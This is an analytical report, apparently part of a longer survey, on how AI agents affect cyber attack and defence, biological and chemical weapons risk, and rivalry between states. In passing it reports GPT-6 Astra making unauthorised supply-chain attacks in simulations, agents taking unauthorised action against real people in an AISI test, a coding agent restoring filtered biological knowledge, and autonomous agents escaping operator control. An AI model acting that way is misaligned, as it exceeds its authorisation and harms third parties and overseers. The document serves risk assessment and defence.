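OpenAI's safety framework has a separate threshold for cyber attack, also called "Critical". A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a goal.

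In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, it said the model had. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that no earlier OpenAI model had received the rating. Alex Goryachev reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, up from 78.5% for the previous model, and found two zero-day vulnerabilities during OpenAI's testing.

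The security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The score of zero at the top level is more informative. The model that solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs could not beat the best-protected real targets, so a "Critical" rating does not mean that a model can break into every system. AISI considers its Zero Energy result to support the rating. Since Zero Energy is one simulated network rather than many real systems, the result is mainly evidence about whether a model can carry out a whole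 attack from a general goal.

### Nearly a thousand flaws in Linux

The same ability helps people who repair software, but until recently they couldn't keep up with it. In April 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had hundreds of possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do. He had not reported them because a person had to check each one first, according to jamesst.one's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. The programmers who maintain the kernel are mostly short of time, and a pile of false alarms would have added to their work.

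By November OpenAI had automated the checking of suspected flaws. In the system described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, scout agents first chose promising parts of the code and analyst agents looked for mistakes in them. Other agents then reproduced each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, tested whether an attacker could use it, and drafted a patch. Leong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that the agents reproduced 1,724 flaws and showed that 948 of them were exploitable.

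Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each exploitable flaw. That price covers both parts of the earlier break-even calculation, the ideas and the checks, including all the failures. OpenAI used a specialised cyber model that it has not released.

Each of the 948 flaws would let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The flaws are serious, particularly on shared servers, but an intruder without an account would first need some other way in.

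This run is a clear case of dual use. The agents had to build a working attack to confirm that a flaw was exploitable, so they produced 948 attacks along with the patches. A criminal or an intelligence agency with the same agents could have kept the attacks and skipped the patching.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. This makes the discoveries somewhat less impressive, but it is encouraging for defenders. If different people and agents tend to find the same flaws, fixing one is more likely to deprive an attacker of a flaw they could use.

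The patches were also drafts for people to review, so finding 948 flaws did not immediately make any computer safer. OpenAI says that maintainers are working through them quickly, but the workload is large. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. *Linux Just Fixed 400 Bugs in a Day* (2026) reports that maintainers published fixes for more than 400 on 19 and 20 July, leaving administrators to work out which ones they needed.

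Agents can also help defenders decide which flaws to patch first. In July Openwall (2026) published one researcher's attempt to sort kernel flaws by severity with Anthropic's Claude models. The models gave each flaw a cheap analysis first and used more expensive ones only when necessary. Even two of the more serious flaws outside the top group turned out not to be emergencies for everyone. If accurate, such a list would help administrators who don't have time to apply every patch at once.

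### Giving defenders a head start

Several programmes aim to give defenders strong models early or cheaply. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced $1 billion of support over six months for water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The support consists of model access, training and technical help, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The programme also increases the use of OpenAI's products, so its value to defenders depends on what they repair with it rather than how many credits they use.

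Another OpenAI programme supports open-source software with the security company Trail of Bits. The company's engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a laboratory that tests programs by feeding them unusual inputs to make them fail. According to OpenAI, this took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that it would normally have taken at least several weeks. The engineers still set the objectives and refined the instructions. Setting up the laboratory is only the start of the work, so the time saved doesn't show how much faster the company can secure software.

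Early access doesn't always reach the people responsible for defence. In April, according to Axios, the US National Security Agency, which both spies and defends, had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, did not. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for a coalition of private companies to support open-source projects, small businesses and the old control systems in water and electricity supply. Owners of such systems often lack both the money and the staff to use a new model, even if they are given access.

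One measure of how long defenders' head start lasts is the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models had about the same cyber ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The comparison does not predict how quickly open models will match the larger jumps since then. Attackers can also avoid waiting for open models by stealing access to a closed model or getting around its safeguards, which is one reason governments and companies argue over the rules for releasing models.

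### Armies that want hacking agents

Armed forces want agents for attack as well as defence. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme. The Army wants agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise the targets they identify. The programme is at an early stage and the quoted document was written for potential contractors, so it is not evidence that the Army already has such agents.

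AI agents appeal to militaries because soldiers who can break into a defended network are scarce and take years to train, whereas a command could run a thousand copies of an agent in one night. An agent inside an enemy network could also keep working after losing contact with its operators.

Losing contact is also the source of the danger. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, calls giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have knowingly attacked the wrong targets before. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but one can share this concern without supporting a moratorium. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it gets from others.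 AISI disclosed that agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

An error of this kind by a military agent could shut down a hospital or damage a neutral country's network. The government responsible might say it was an accident, but the victim would have little reason to believe this.

States already use partly autonomous AI agents in cyber attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty targets. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent would run a whole operation against well-defended networks for weeks or months, without continuous human oversight. It would have to keep its own computers running, coordinate its copies, pay for what it used and avoid detection. A five-hour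 run on Zero Energy tests hardly any of these abilities.

Such agents would make attacks cheaper for states that already have skilled hackers, but criminal groups and weaker states might gain more because they would get skills they lack. The worst outcomes are less likely and harder to estimate. An agent might disrupt a network that a country also uses to control nuclear weapons, and that country's government could mistake the accident for the start of an attack. Operators might also lose control of an agent that could keep itself running. Extrapolating from a doubling time of eight months suggests that these agents could be feasible between 2028 and 2030, but this assumes that tests on short tasks predict performance in operations that last months.

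### From discovery to installed patch

An analyst can judge who gains from faster discovery of flaws by comparing two periods. The first is the time from the discovery of a flaw until attackers have a working exploit, a program or method that takes advantage of the flaw. The second is the time from discovery until the owner of a particular machine has installed a patch. If the first period is shorter, the machine is open to attack for the difference.

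The second period continues after a patch is published, as happened with the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. Voss records that the kernel's security team learned of the flaw on 23 March 2026 and added a patch to the main source code nine days later, on 1 April. The discoverers made the flaw public on 29 April. In a forum discussion of the news by xeeeeeeeeeeenu and others, one commenter said that most major distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, were still preparing the update. A forum comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the update was delayed for weeks after the patch was written.

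Suppose the battery company has two computers with the same flaw. One is an office server that installs each patch a month after publication. The other is an old test-bench controller that gets no patches and that the company will scrap after 60 months. Without agents, the quicker side, whether attacker or defender, finds the flaw in month 10, and the other side would find it in month 20. Agents make both sides ten times faster, so they find it in months 1 and 2.

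For simplicity, the example also assumes that defenders publish a patch as soon as they find the flaw, and that attackers who find it themselves can use it at once. If defenders find it first, attackers study the patch to learn about the flaw, which takes two months without agents and one day with agents. The table shows how long attackers have an exploit that works on each machine.

| Who finds the flaw first | Server with monthly patches | Server with same-day patches | Old controller |
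|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, without agents | 11 months | 10 months | 50 months |
| Attackers, with agents on both sides | 2 months | 1 month | 59 months |
| Defenders, without agents | 0 | 0 | 48 months |
| Defenders, with agents on both sides | 29 days | 0 | 59 months |

If each side is equally likely to be first, agents cut the average danger period for the monthly server from 5.5 months to about 1.5, but lengthen it for the controller from 49 months to 59. The server benefits because defenders soon find what attackers have found, whereas the controller never benefits from what defenders find.

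A server patched monthly does become less safe in one case, when defenders find the flaw first. Attackers used to need two months to learn from the patch how to exploit the flaw, so a month's delay was harmless. Once they need only a day, the same delay leaves the server exposed for 29 days. This explains the NCSC's advice to install patches within hours.

The result also depends on both sides having agents. If only attackers had them, the average danger period for the monthly server would rise to 14.5 months. If only defenders had them, the server would be safe in this example, but the controller would still be worse off than before, with an average danger period of 56.5 months. Attackers can use every published patch to work out where to look on machines that will never receive it. A programme that gives agents only to defenders can therefore harm the owners of old equipment, unless those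 owners also get help replacing or disconnecting it.

In practice, flaws don't appear one at a time, and an exploit can exist without being used in an attack. Many attackers would never bother with a battery test bench. But an analyst can replace the assumed dates with an organisation's own records, and most IT departments can look up the time from publication to installation.

### Why defenders might win in the long run

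Defenders have some advantages that attackers can't copy. A software maker can use agents to search its code for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen it. A patch protects everyone who installs it, and attackers who relied on the flaw then have to find another. Network owners can place alarms where an intruder is likely to go, because they control the design. Advantages of this kind are the basis for RAND's expectation that AI could help defenders most by removing flaws before anyone uses them.

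Whether the supply of flaws runs low depends on how quickly programmers add new ones. Suppose a large program has 2,000 serious flaws. Every six months, agents find and fix half of those present, and new code adds another 100. The total falls to about 310 after two years and levels off at 200. If companies use agents to write twice as much code at the same quality, it levels off at 400. Attackers may need only one flaw, but at either level they have to search much harder to find it than they did at the start.

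OpenAI found with Linux that stronger models discover more vulnerabilities, which is a reason for caution. A new model may find flaws in code where an earlier one found none, so each new model might start another race between attackers and defenders to find them. Defenders would probably win more of these races if they got each model first.

So far, the evidence that repairs have increased is stronger than the evidence that damage has. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, officials still had not seen exploitation of flaws rise as much as discoveries had (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By then, the kernel's maintainers had fixed more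 than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

### Why the next few years could be worse

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using frameworks that security testers had developed, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The total number of attacks may not have risen, because some attackers may simply have switched to AI tools. Still, the NCSC says that these tools increase the speed, scale and persistence of attacks and reduce their cost.

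The attackers exploited only weaknesses that were already known. If attackers can succeed with flaws that people have known about for years, discovery isn't what holds defenders back, and more reports of Linux flaws won't help an organisation that hasn't installed last year's patches.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker can run an agent against a hundred networks and ignore the ninety it crashes. A hospital can't accept an agent that takes patient records offline while installing a patch, so someone has to test the change, schedule it for a quiet hour and get permission. Better models may make such errors rarer, but someone will still have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

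Organisations with the oldest equipment have the least room for error. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames organisations that have bought "tech on the cheap" and left old weaknesses unfixed. Industrial equipment often stays in use for decades, so the dangerous period could last much longer for a water company than for an online shop that updates its servers every night.

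The two views are compatible because they apply to different owners and periods. An analyst could track three figures to judge which view better fits a given sector: the time its organisations take to install urgent patches, the share of machines that can no longer receive patches, and the number of successful attacks that exploited a flaw after a patch was available. A water utility with a high share of unsupported machines will gain little from free access to a model. It needs money for new controllers and, until they arrive, an engineer who can disconnect the old ones from the internet.

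## Biological and chemical threats and defences

Checking an idea in biology or chemistry is much slower than checking a suspected software flaw. Someone usually has to grow the cells or make the compound, and the result may take days and still be ambiguous. The speed at which agents have learned to attack computers is therefore a poor guide to how much they help anyone make a biological or chemical weapon.

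Assessments of this danger often confuse three abilities of AI systems: giving information, such as explaining why an experiment failed; doing computational design, such as proposing a protein of a particular shape; and getting laboratory work done, by guiding a person or controlling robots. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that biosecurity debates often treat help with information as if it were the ability to carry out research. It finds that agents are increasingly good at planning long projects and coordinating software and robots, but still weak at manual technique, interpreting ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting.

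Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of working out what to do, and then a 10% chance of doing it correctly at the bench. The beginner succeeds 5% of the time. Perfect advice doubles that to 10%, but the bench work still fails nine times in ten, and a better design doesn't help someone who can't make it. Bench skill is also hard to learn from a model, because people pick up much of it by watching and practising, and seldom write it down.

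### What beginners achieved with AI

Models could answer difficult laboratory questions well before anyone had tested whether the answers helped. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes a test of 322 questions about practical problems, which 57 expert virologists helped develop. OpenAI's o3 model beat 95% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. The article concluded that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people could now have skills that once belonged to a few hundred. GPT-5.6 Sol later beat every model tested before it on three of four knowledge benchmarks, with OpenAI's content filters switched off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

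The "orders of magnitude" follow only if good answers lead to successful experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled virus production. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Nobody taught the participants technique or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

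Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and professional forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

With only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks and learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a tenfold effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

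The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for some work, but often made mistakes when a task required exact details, and a beginner can't easily spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A real project would have been harder in some ways, because the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials. However, the models are now more than a year old, and participants mostly asked them questions rather than handing work to an agent. Someone should repeat the trial with current agents, preferably with enough people to detect a doubling.

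### Agents that design proteins

Computational design has improved faster than beginners' bench work, partly because agents can use specialised biological software that once required an expert. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading models at RAND. Many scored close to 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All did worse when given a realistic scenario in which they had to work out what was needed.

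The RAND team also had agents operate two of the tools. Most could do it, but not every time, and they often failed because of ordinary data-handling mistakes. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert user may struggle to predict which instructions will work. The leading closed models frequently refused the riskier tasks, or a filter stopped them, so their scores are an uncertain guide to what they could do without safeguards.

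Two AI companies have since had proteins designed by their models made and tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports a test in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Many medicines work by binding to a target protein. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs bound (10.9%), with at least one success for every target. Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The original paper on one such model reported a success rate of 19%, though in a separate experiment. In a second test, the GPT-6 designs started from antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound (70%).

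Even with an 11% hit rate, a laboratory that tests 30 designs has a 97% chance of finding at least one that binds, if designs succeed independently.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes Anthropic campaigns of one or two days in which Claude models researched each target, installed open-source design tools, ran them and ranked the results. Two outside laboratories made the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, as did 49% of those Claude had ranked first. In the campaigns where Claude Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, the computing budget was about $950 per successful binder, excluding the cost of making and testing it.

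No person influenced a design decision after a campaign began, so a count of human interventions would be close to zero. But the agents started with about 16,000 words of instructions, a third of which was scientific guidance from people who knew how to run such a project. Anthropic published the instructions, so other laboratories can now use them too.

To become a medicine, a protein that binds to its target must also be safe, reach the right part of the body and survive there long enough to work. Most of this still has to be tested in animals and people.

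### Choosing experiments and running them

A laboratory makes many small decisions between a design and a finished result. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks related to wet-lab work (experiments with real samples). The tasks test whether an agent can interpret raw data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that published papers tend to leave out. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but even a perfect score would not show that an agent can handle a sample.

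Deciding what to do next appears harder than interpreting the last result. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for the next step. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. The scores may be slightly unfair, because the criteria came from what each laboratory decided, and a different experiment might have been just as good.

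Robots can replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. Scientific American reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and made a protein for about 40% less than the previous benchmark. Buntz (2026) cautions in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the AI was not responsible for all of the saving. The work also suited a robot because it repeated one standard reaction with different ingredients.

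*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) finds the greatest dual-use risk in combining capable agents with self-driving laboratories and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. For people who could use such laboratories, access may matter more than skill. Cloud laboratories are also a good place to stop misuse, because they have staff, keep records and can control access. King would require a person to authorise high-risk experiments there, and would install physical safety locks that work independently of the software.

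There is less public evidence about agents and chemical weapons. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues got a drug-discovery model to propose lethal compounds. The demonstration covered only design. Anyone who wanted to use such a compound would still have to make, store and deliver it without being poisoned or caught.

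### When an agent can undo a safeguard

Some developers of biological models try to prevent misuse by filtering the training data. A model trained without the genomes of dangerous viruses should be worse at predicting or designing them. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black and published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that this protection is weakening. If the missing data is public, a skilled person can train an open-weight model on it, and coding agents now supply much of the skill needed.

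Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to restore part of the biological knowledge that developers had filtered out of an open model. The work took a weekend and less than $1,000, and the agent never refused. The effect was clear on the data used for the extra training, but not statistically significant on a smaller set the model hadn't seen. Earlier researchers had also published useful code. The experiment probably didn't increase the danger, since better public models already existed, but it shows that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

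Data that isn't public is harder to restore. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. If harmful abilities depend on data this expensive, even an excellent coding agent will make little progress without it. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict access to the most dangerous new datasets, but admit that some narrow abilities may need very little data.

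### Beginners, trained groups and states

The same agent helps some people more than others. A beginner gains information but can't tell when it is wrong, and may have no laboratory to work in. A trained group can spot bad advice, operate the equipment and use an agent to fill one or two gaps in its expertise. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* therefore ranks well-funded non-state groups with access to automated laboratories, along with some threats to agriculture, above lone amateurs as near-term concerns.

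Training and money don't guarantee success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, although it did kill people with a chemical weapon. An agent good at troubleshooting might have helped such a group more than it would help any beginner.

A state programme already has scientists, laboratories and suppliers, so it would gain less from explanations than from testing far more designs, particularly if its own experts could pick out the promising ones. Biosecurity researchers say that AI raises the floor when it lets more people do something already known, and raises the ceiling when it lets experts do something new.

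Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons follow a similar division. A model reaches the lower one when it could significantly help people make a kind of weapon that already exists, while the higher one concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

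OpenAI made a similar distinction in the 2025 version of its framework. The "High" level covers help that lets people with basic training create known threats. The "Critical" level covers help that lets experts develop highly dangerous new ones. It also covers a system that could complete the whole laboratory cycle for a threat without a person, so it takes physical ability into account.

The beginners' trial is consistent with Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 5.5. The model is more than a year newer than those in the trial, and a company can reasonably apply safeguards before anyone has shown that a beginner would succeed. The distinction between known and novel weapons also matters to defenders. A health service may have tests, treatments or vaccines for a known disease, but would have to develop them for a new one while people were falling ill.

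### Screening orders

Someone with a harmful design usually has to buy materials, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Righetti and colleagues favour making this screening mandatory, because a coding agent can rewrite software but can't easily get around a supplier that won't ship. A voluntary system is much weaker, because even if nine companies in ten screen their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth.

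Screening that matches sequences against a database works best for known threats. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that novel designs could escape it because they resemble nothing in the database. Defenders can respond with AI tools that predict what a sequence does. Wittmann and colleagues (2025, cited by GovAI) used AI to identify designs that existing screening had missed.

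How well screening works in practice depends largely on false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, of which ten are dangerous. A screen that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged orders is dangerous. Reviewers who see almost only false alarms will probably start to approve orders too quickly. If an agent could cut the false alarms to 100 by gathering each customer's publications and safety approvals, the same staff could spend about nine times as long on each order still flagged.

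Chemical suppliers can apply the same principle, but many industrial chemicals have both peaceful and harmful uses, so they often learn more from the buyer's identity and purpose than from the product.

### Detecting an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the size of the response depends heavily on how early someone notices the outbreak. An outbreak that starts with ten cases and doubles every week would reach 320 new cases a week after five weeks and 2,560 after eight. Finding it at five weeks instead of eight would leave doctors with an eighth as many patients to trace, whether the disease came from a laboratory or a market.

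Health agencies can look for unusual genetic material in sewage, clusters of odd symptoms in hospital records, or a sudden rise in sales of certain medicines. Agents could read all of this every day. The work requires interpreting messy raw data, an ability that OpenAI's laboratory benchmark tests. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection, decisions and crisis response, but also to help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons. Their paper draws on five expert workshops and sets out research questions, but it doesn't measure either effect.

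An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. A health department that receives fifty warnings a week and has two people to investigate them may do no better than one with no agents. Adding sampling sites and laboratory technicians could help more than improving the model.

Chemical attacks leave much less time to respond. Victims may fall ill within minutes, so detectors, masks, antidotes and ambulance crews trained to use them must already be in place. A research agent could help develop a more sensitive detector or a longer-lasting antidote years ahead, but it can't do much during the attack.

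### Vaccines, treatments and the time they take

Protein design could contribute directly to treatments. The proteins in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests bind to chosen targets, as antibody medicines do. An agent that finds a good binder in two days may save a research team months. OpenAI also offers a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.2% on predicting how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the results, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Its lead was smaller on medicinal chemistry, where it scored 27.5% against 25.1%.

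For vaccines, though, design may already be the quick part of development. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists finalised the design of a COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about 340 days after the sequence was published. The other 338 days were spent mostly on trials, manufacturing and review, so an agent that designed the same vaccine instantly would have shortened the process by less than 1%.

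If agents made design ten times faster for both attackers and defenders, an imaginary weapons programme that takes 24 months, including four for design, would save more than three and a half months. A vaccine that takes 11 months, including two days for design, would save less than two days. In the design step, the attacker would therefore have a clear advantage.

However, the two periods begin at different times. The attacker's 24 months pass in secret, and shortening that time may make an attack earlier or more likely, but not more deadly. The defenders' 11 months pass while the disease is spreading, so every month they save prevents illness. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, aims to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which would save almost eight months in this example.

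Reaching 100 days depends mainly on work done before an outbreak. Researchers can test prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that a vaccine for a new member of the family requires only a small change. Governments can pay to keep factories ready and have regulators approve trial plans in advance. Agents could help to choose the prototypes and improve production, as GPT-5 did when it lowered the cost of making a protein, but nobody can shorten the weeks it takes to see whether volunteers develop immunity and stay healthy.

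Good masks and equipment that cleans indoor air work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified. They need hardly any new research, so a government that wants protection soon could start buying them now.

### Protective research by governments

Companies have little reason to develop a treatment for an attack that may never happen, so governments pay for much of this work. AI companies have begun to offer governments tools for it. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, for example, is meant to give advanced biological models to public health and defence researchers.

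Safeguards against attackers can also obstruct these researchers. The closed models refused many requests from RAND's team, particularly those involving viral proteins, even though the team was assessing risks for the public good. King warns that suppressing such abilities broadly would impede medicine, public health and defensive research. Checking who users are would allow fewer refusals, but a small public laboratory in a poor country may find the checks harder to pass than a large drug company does.

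Protective research can create danger. A project that collects unknown viruses to prepare vaccines also produces data that someone could use to train a harmful model. Before funding such a project, a government could ask whether the vaccine developers need all of the data and whether anyone else needs any of it.

Defensive research can alarm other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but allows protective work, and it has no inspectors to check which a country is doing. If a country's AI agents suddenly begin testing thousands of designs a month for its defence ministry, a rival may suspect a weapons programme and start one of its own. Members exchange yearly declarations describing their biodefence facilities and staff, but these reveal little about a programme that does most of its design work on rented computers.

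## Whether a research lead lasts and how rivals respond

A government that suspects a rival of running a secret weapons programme has to judge how far ahead the programme could get and whether there is time to catch up. A lead in research agents becomes lasting military superiority only if four conditions hold. The agents' discoveries must make a large difference in war, and that difference must come too suddenly for rivals to adapt. Rivals must be unable to copy the agents or their discoveries. The leader must also put the discoveries into military use before its lead runs out.

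Even if each of the four conditions is fairly likely, they may be unlikely to all be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is 6%.

Faster research makes a short lead more valuable. If two rival countries both start doing research ten times faster and one stays six months behind the other, the gap between them equals five years of progress at the old pace.

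A country can lose a research lead if it is slow to put its inventions into service. Suppose one country invents a better sensor and takes 60 months to field it. A rival steals the idea six months later but needs only 48 months, so it has working sensors six months before the inventor. The political scientist James Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that best uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, he argues that achieving this efficiency depends more on politics and organisation than on AI. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

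### Gradual, abrupt and narrow gains

Pruet and colleagues describe three ways in which AI might improve as a country puts more computing power and other resources into it. The gains could be gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They could be abrupt, giving a decisive advantage to a country that crosses some threshold slightly before its rivals. Or AI could become extraordinary in a few narrow areas and remain ordinary elsewhere, which the paper calls "spiky AI".

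Cyberattacks look most like the narrow case. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded in every completed run. A jump like this can happen even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If an attack has 30 steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it works about 74% of the time.

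How the gains arrive affects what a lagging country should do. Pruet and colleagues describe a qualitative scenario in which the leading state can race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two sides roughly level. The lagging state, which can never catch up, can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

The values in the table below are invented. Racing gives the leader an advantage worth 10 points if gains are gradual and 100 if they are abrupt, and the lagging state loses the same amount. Sabotage takes 30 points from each side through damage and retaliation, and if it works, neither side gets the advantage. It has a 60% chance of working early on, but only 20% later, when the leader's agents help protect its data centres. Each cell gives the leader's average result first and the lagging state's second.

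| What the two states do | Gradual gains | Abrupt gains |
|---|---|---|
| Leader accepts parity, lagging state waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Leader races, lagging state waits | +10, −10 | +100, −100 |
| Leader races, lagging state sabotages early | −26, −34 | +10, −70 |
| Leader races, lagging state sabotages late | −22, −38 | +50, −110 |

If gains are gradual, the lagging state does best to wait, because it would lose more from sabotage than from the disadvantage sabotage would prevent. If gains are abrupt, it loses 70 points on average by sabotaging early and 100 by waiting. Late sabotage is worse than doing nothing, so a government that expects an abrupt gain has a reason to act soon.

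The leader's result is more worrying because it races even when it expects early sabotage, averaging +10 by racing and zero by accepting parity. With these values, the lagging state benefits from sabotage once the chance of success passes 30%, but the threat stops the leader from racing only once that chance passes 70%. Between 30% and 70%, the leader races and the lagging state attacks.

In the narrow case, whether early sabotage beats waiting depends on the area. At a 60% chance of success, sabotage is better once the expected loss passes 50 points. A country might lose much less than that if a rival had excellent protein-design agents, but more if the rival's agents could disable the country's military communications.

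*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies a different game, in which neither side can attack. Two identical countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. When both think the prize for being first outweighs the risk, both tend to speed up. They can then get stuck, because neither can slow down alone without losing out, although both would gain by slowing down together. Cooperation becomes more stable when they think the risks outweigh the prize. In both games, a larger expected prize makes restraint harder.

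### Decisive advantage for the first state

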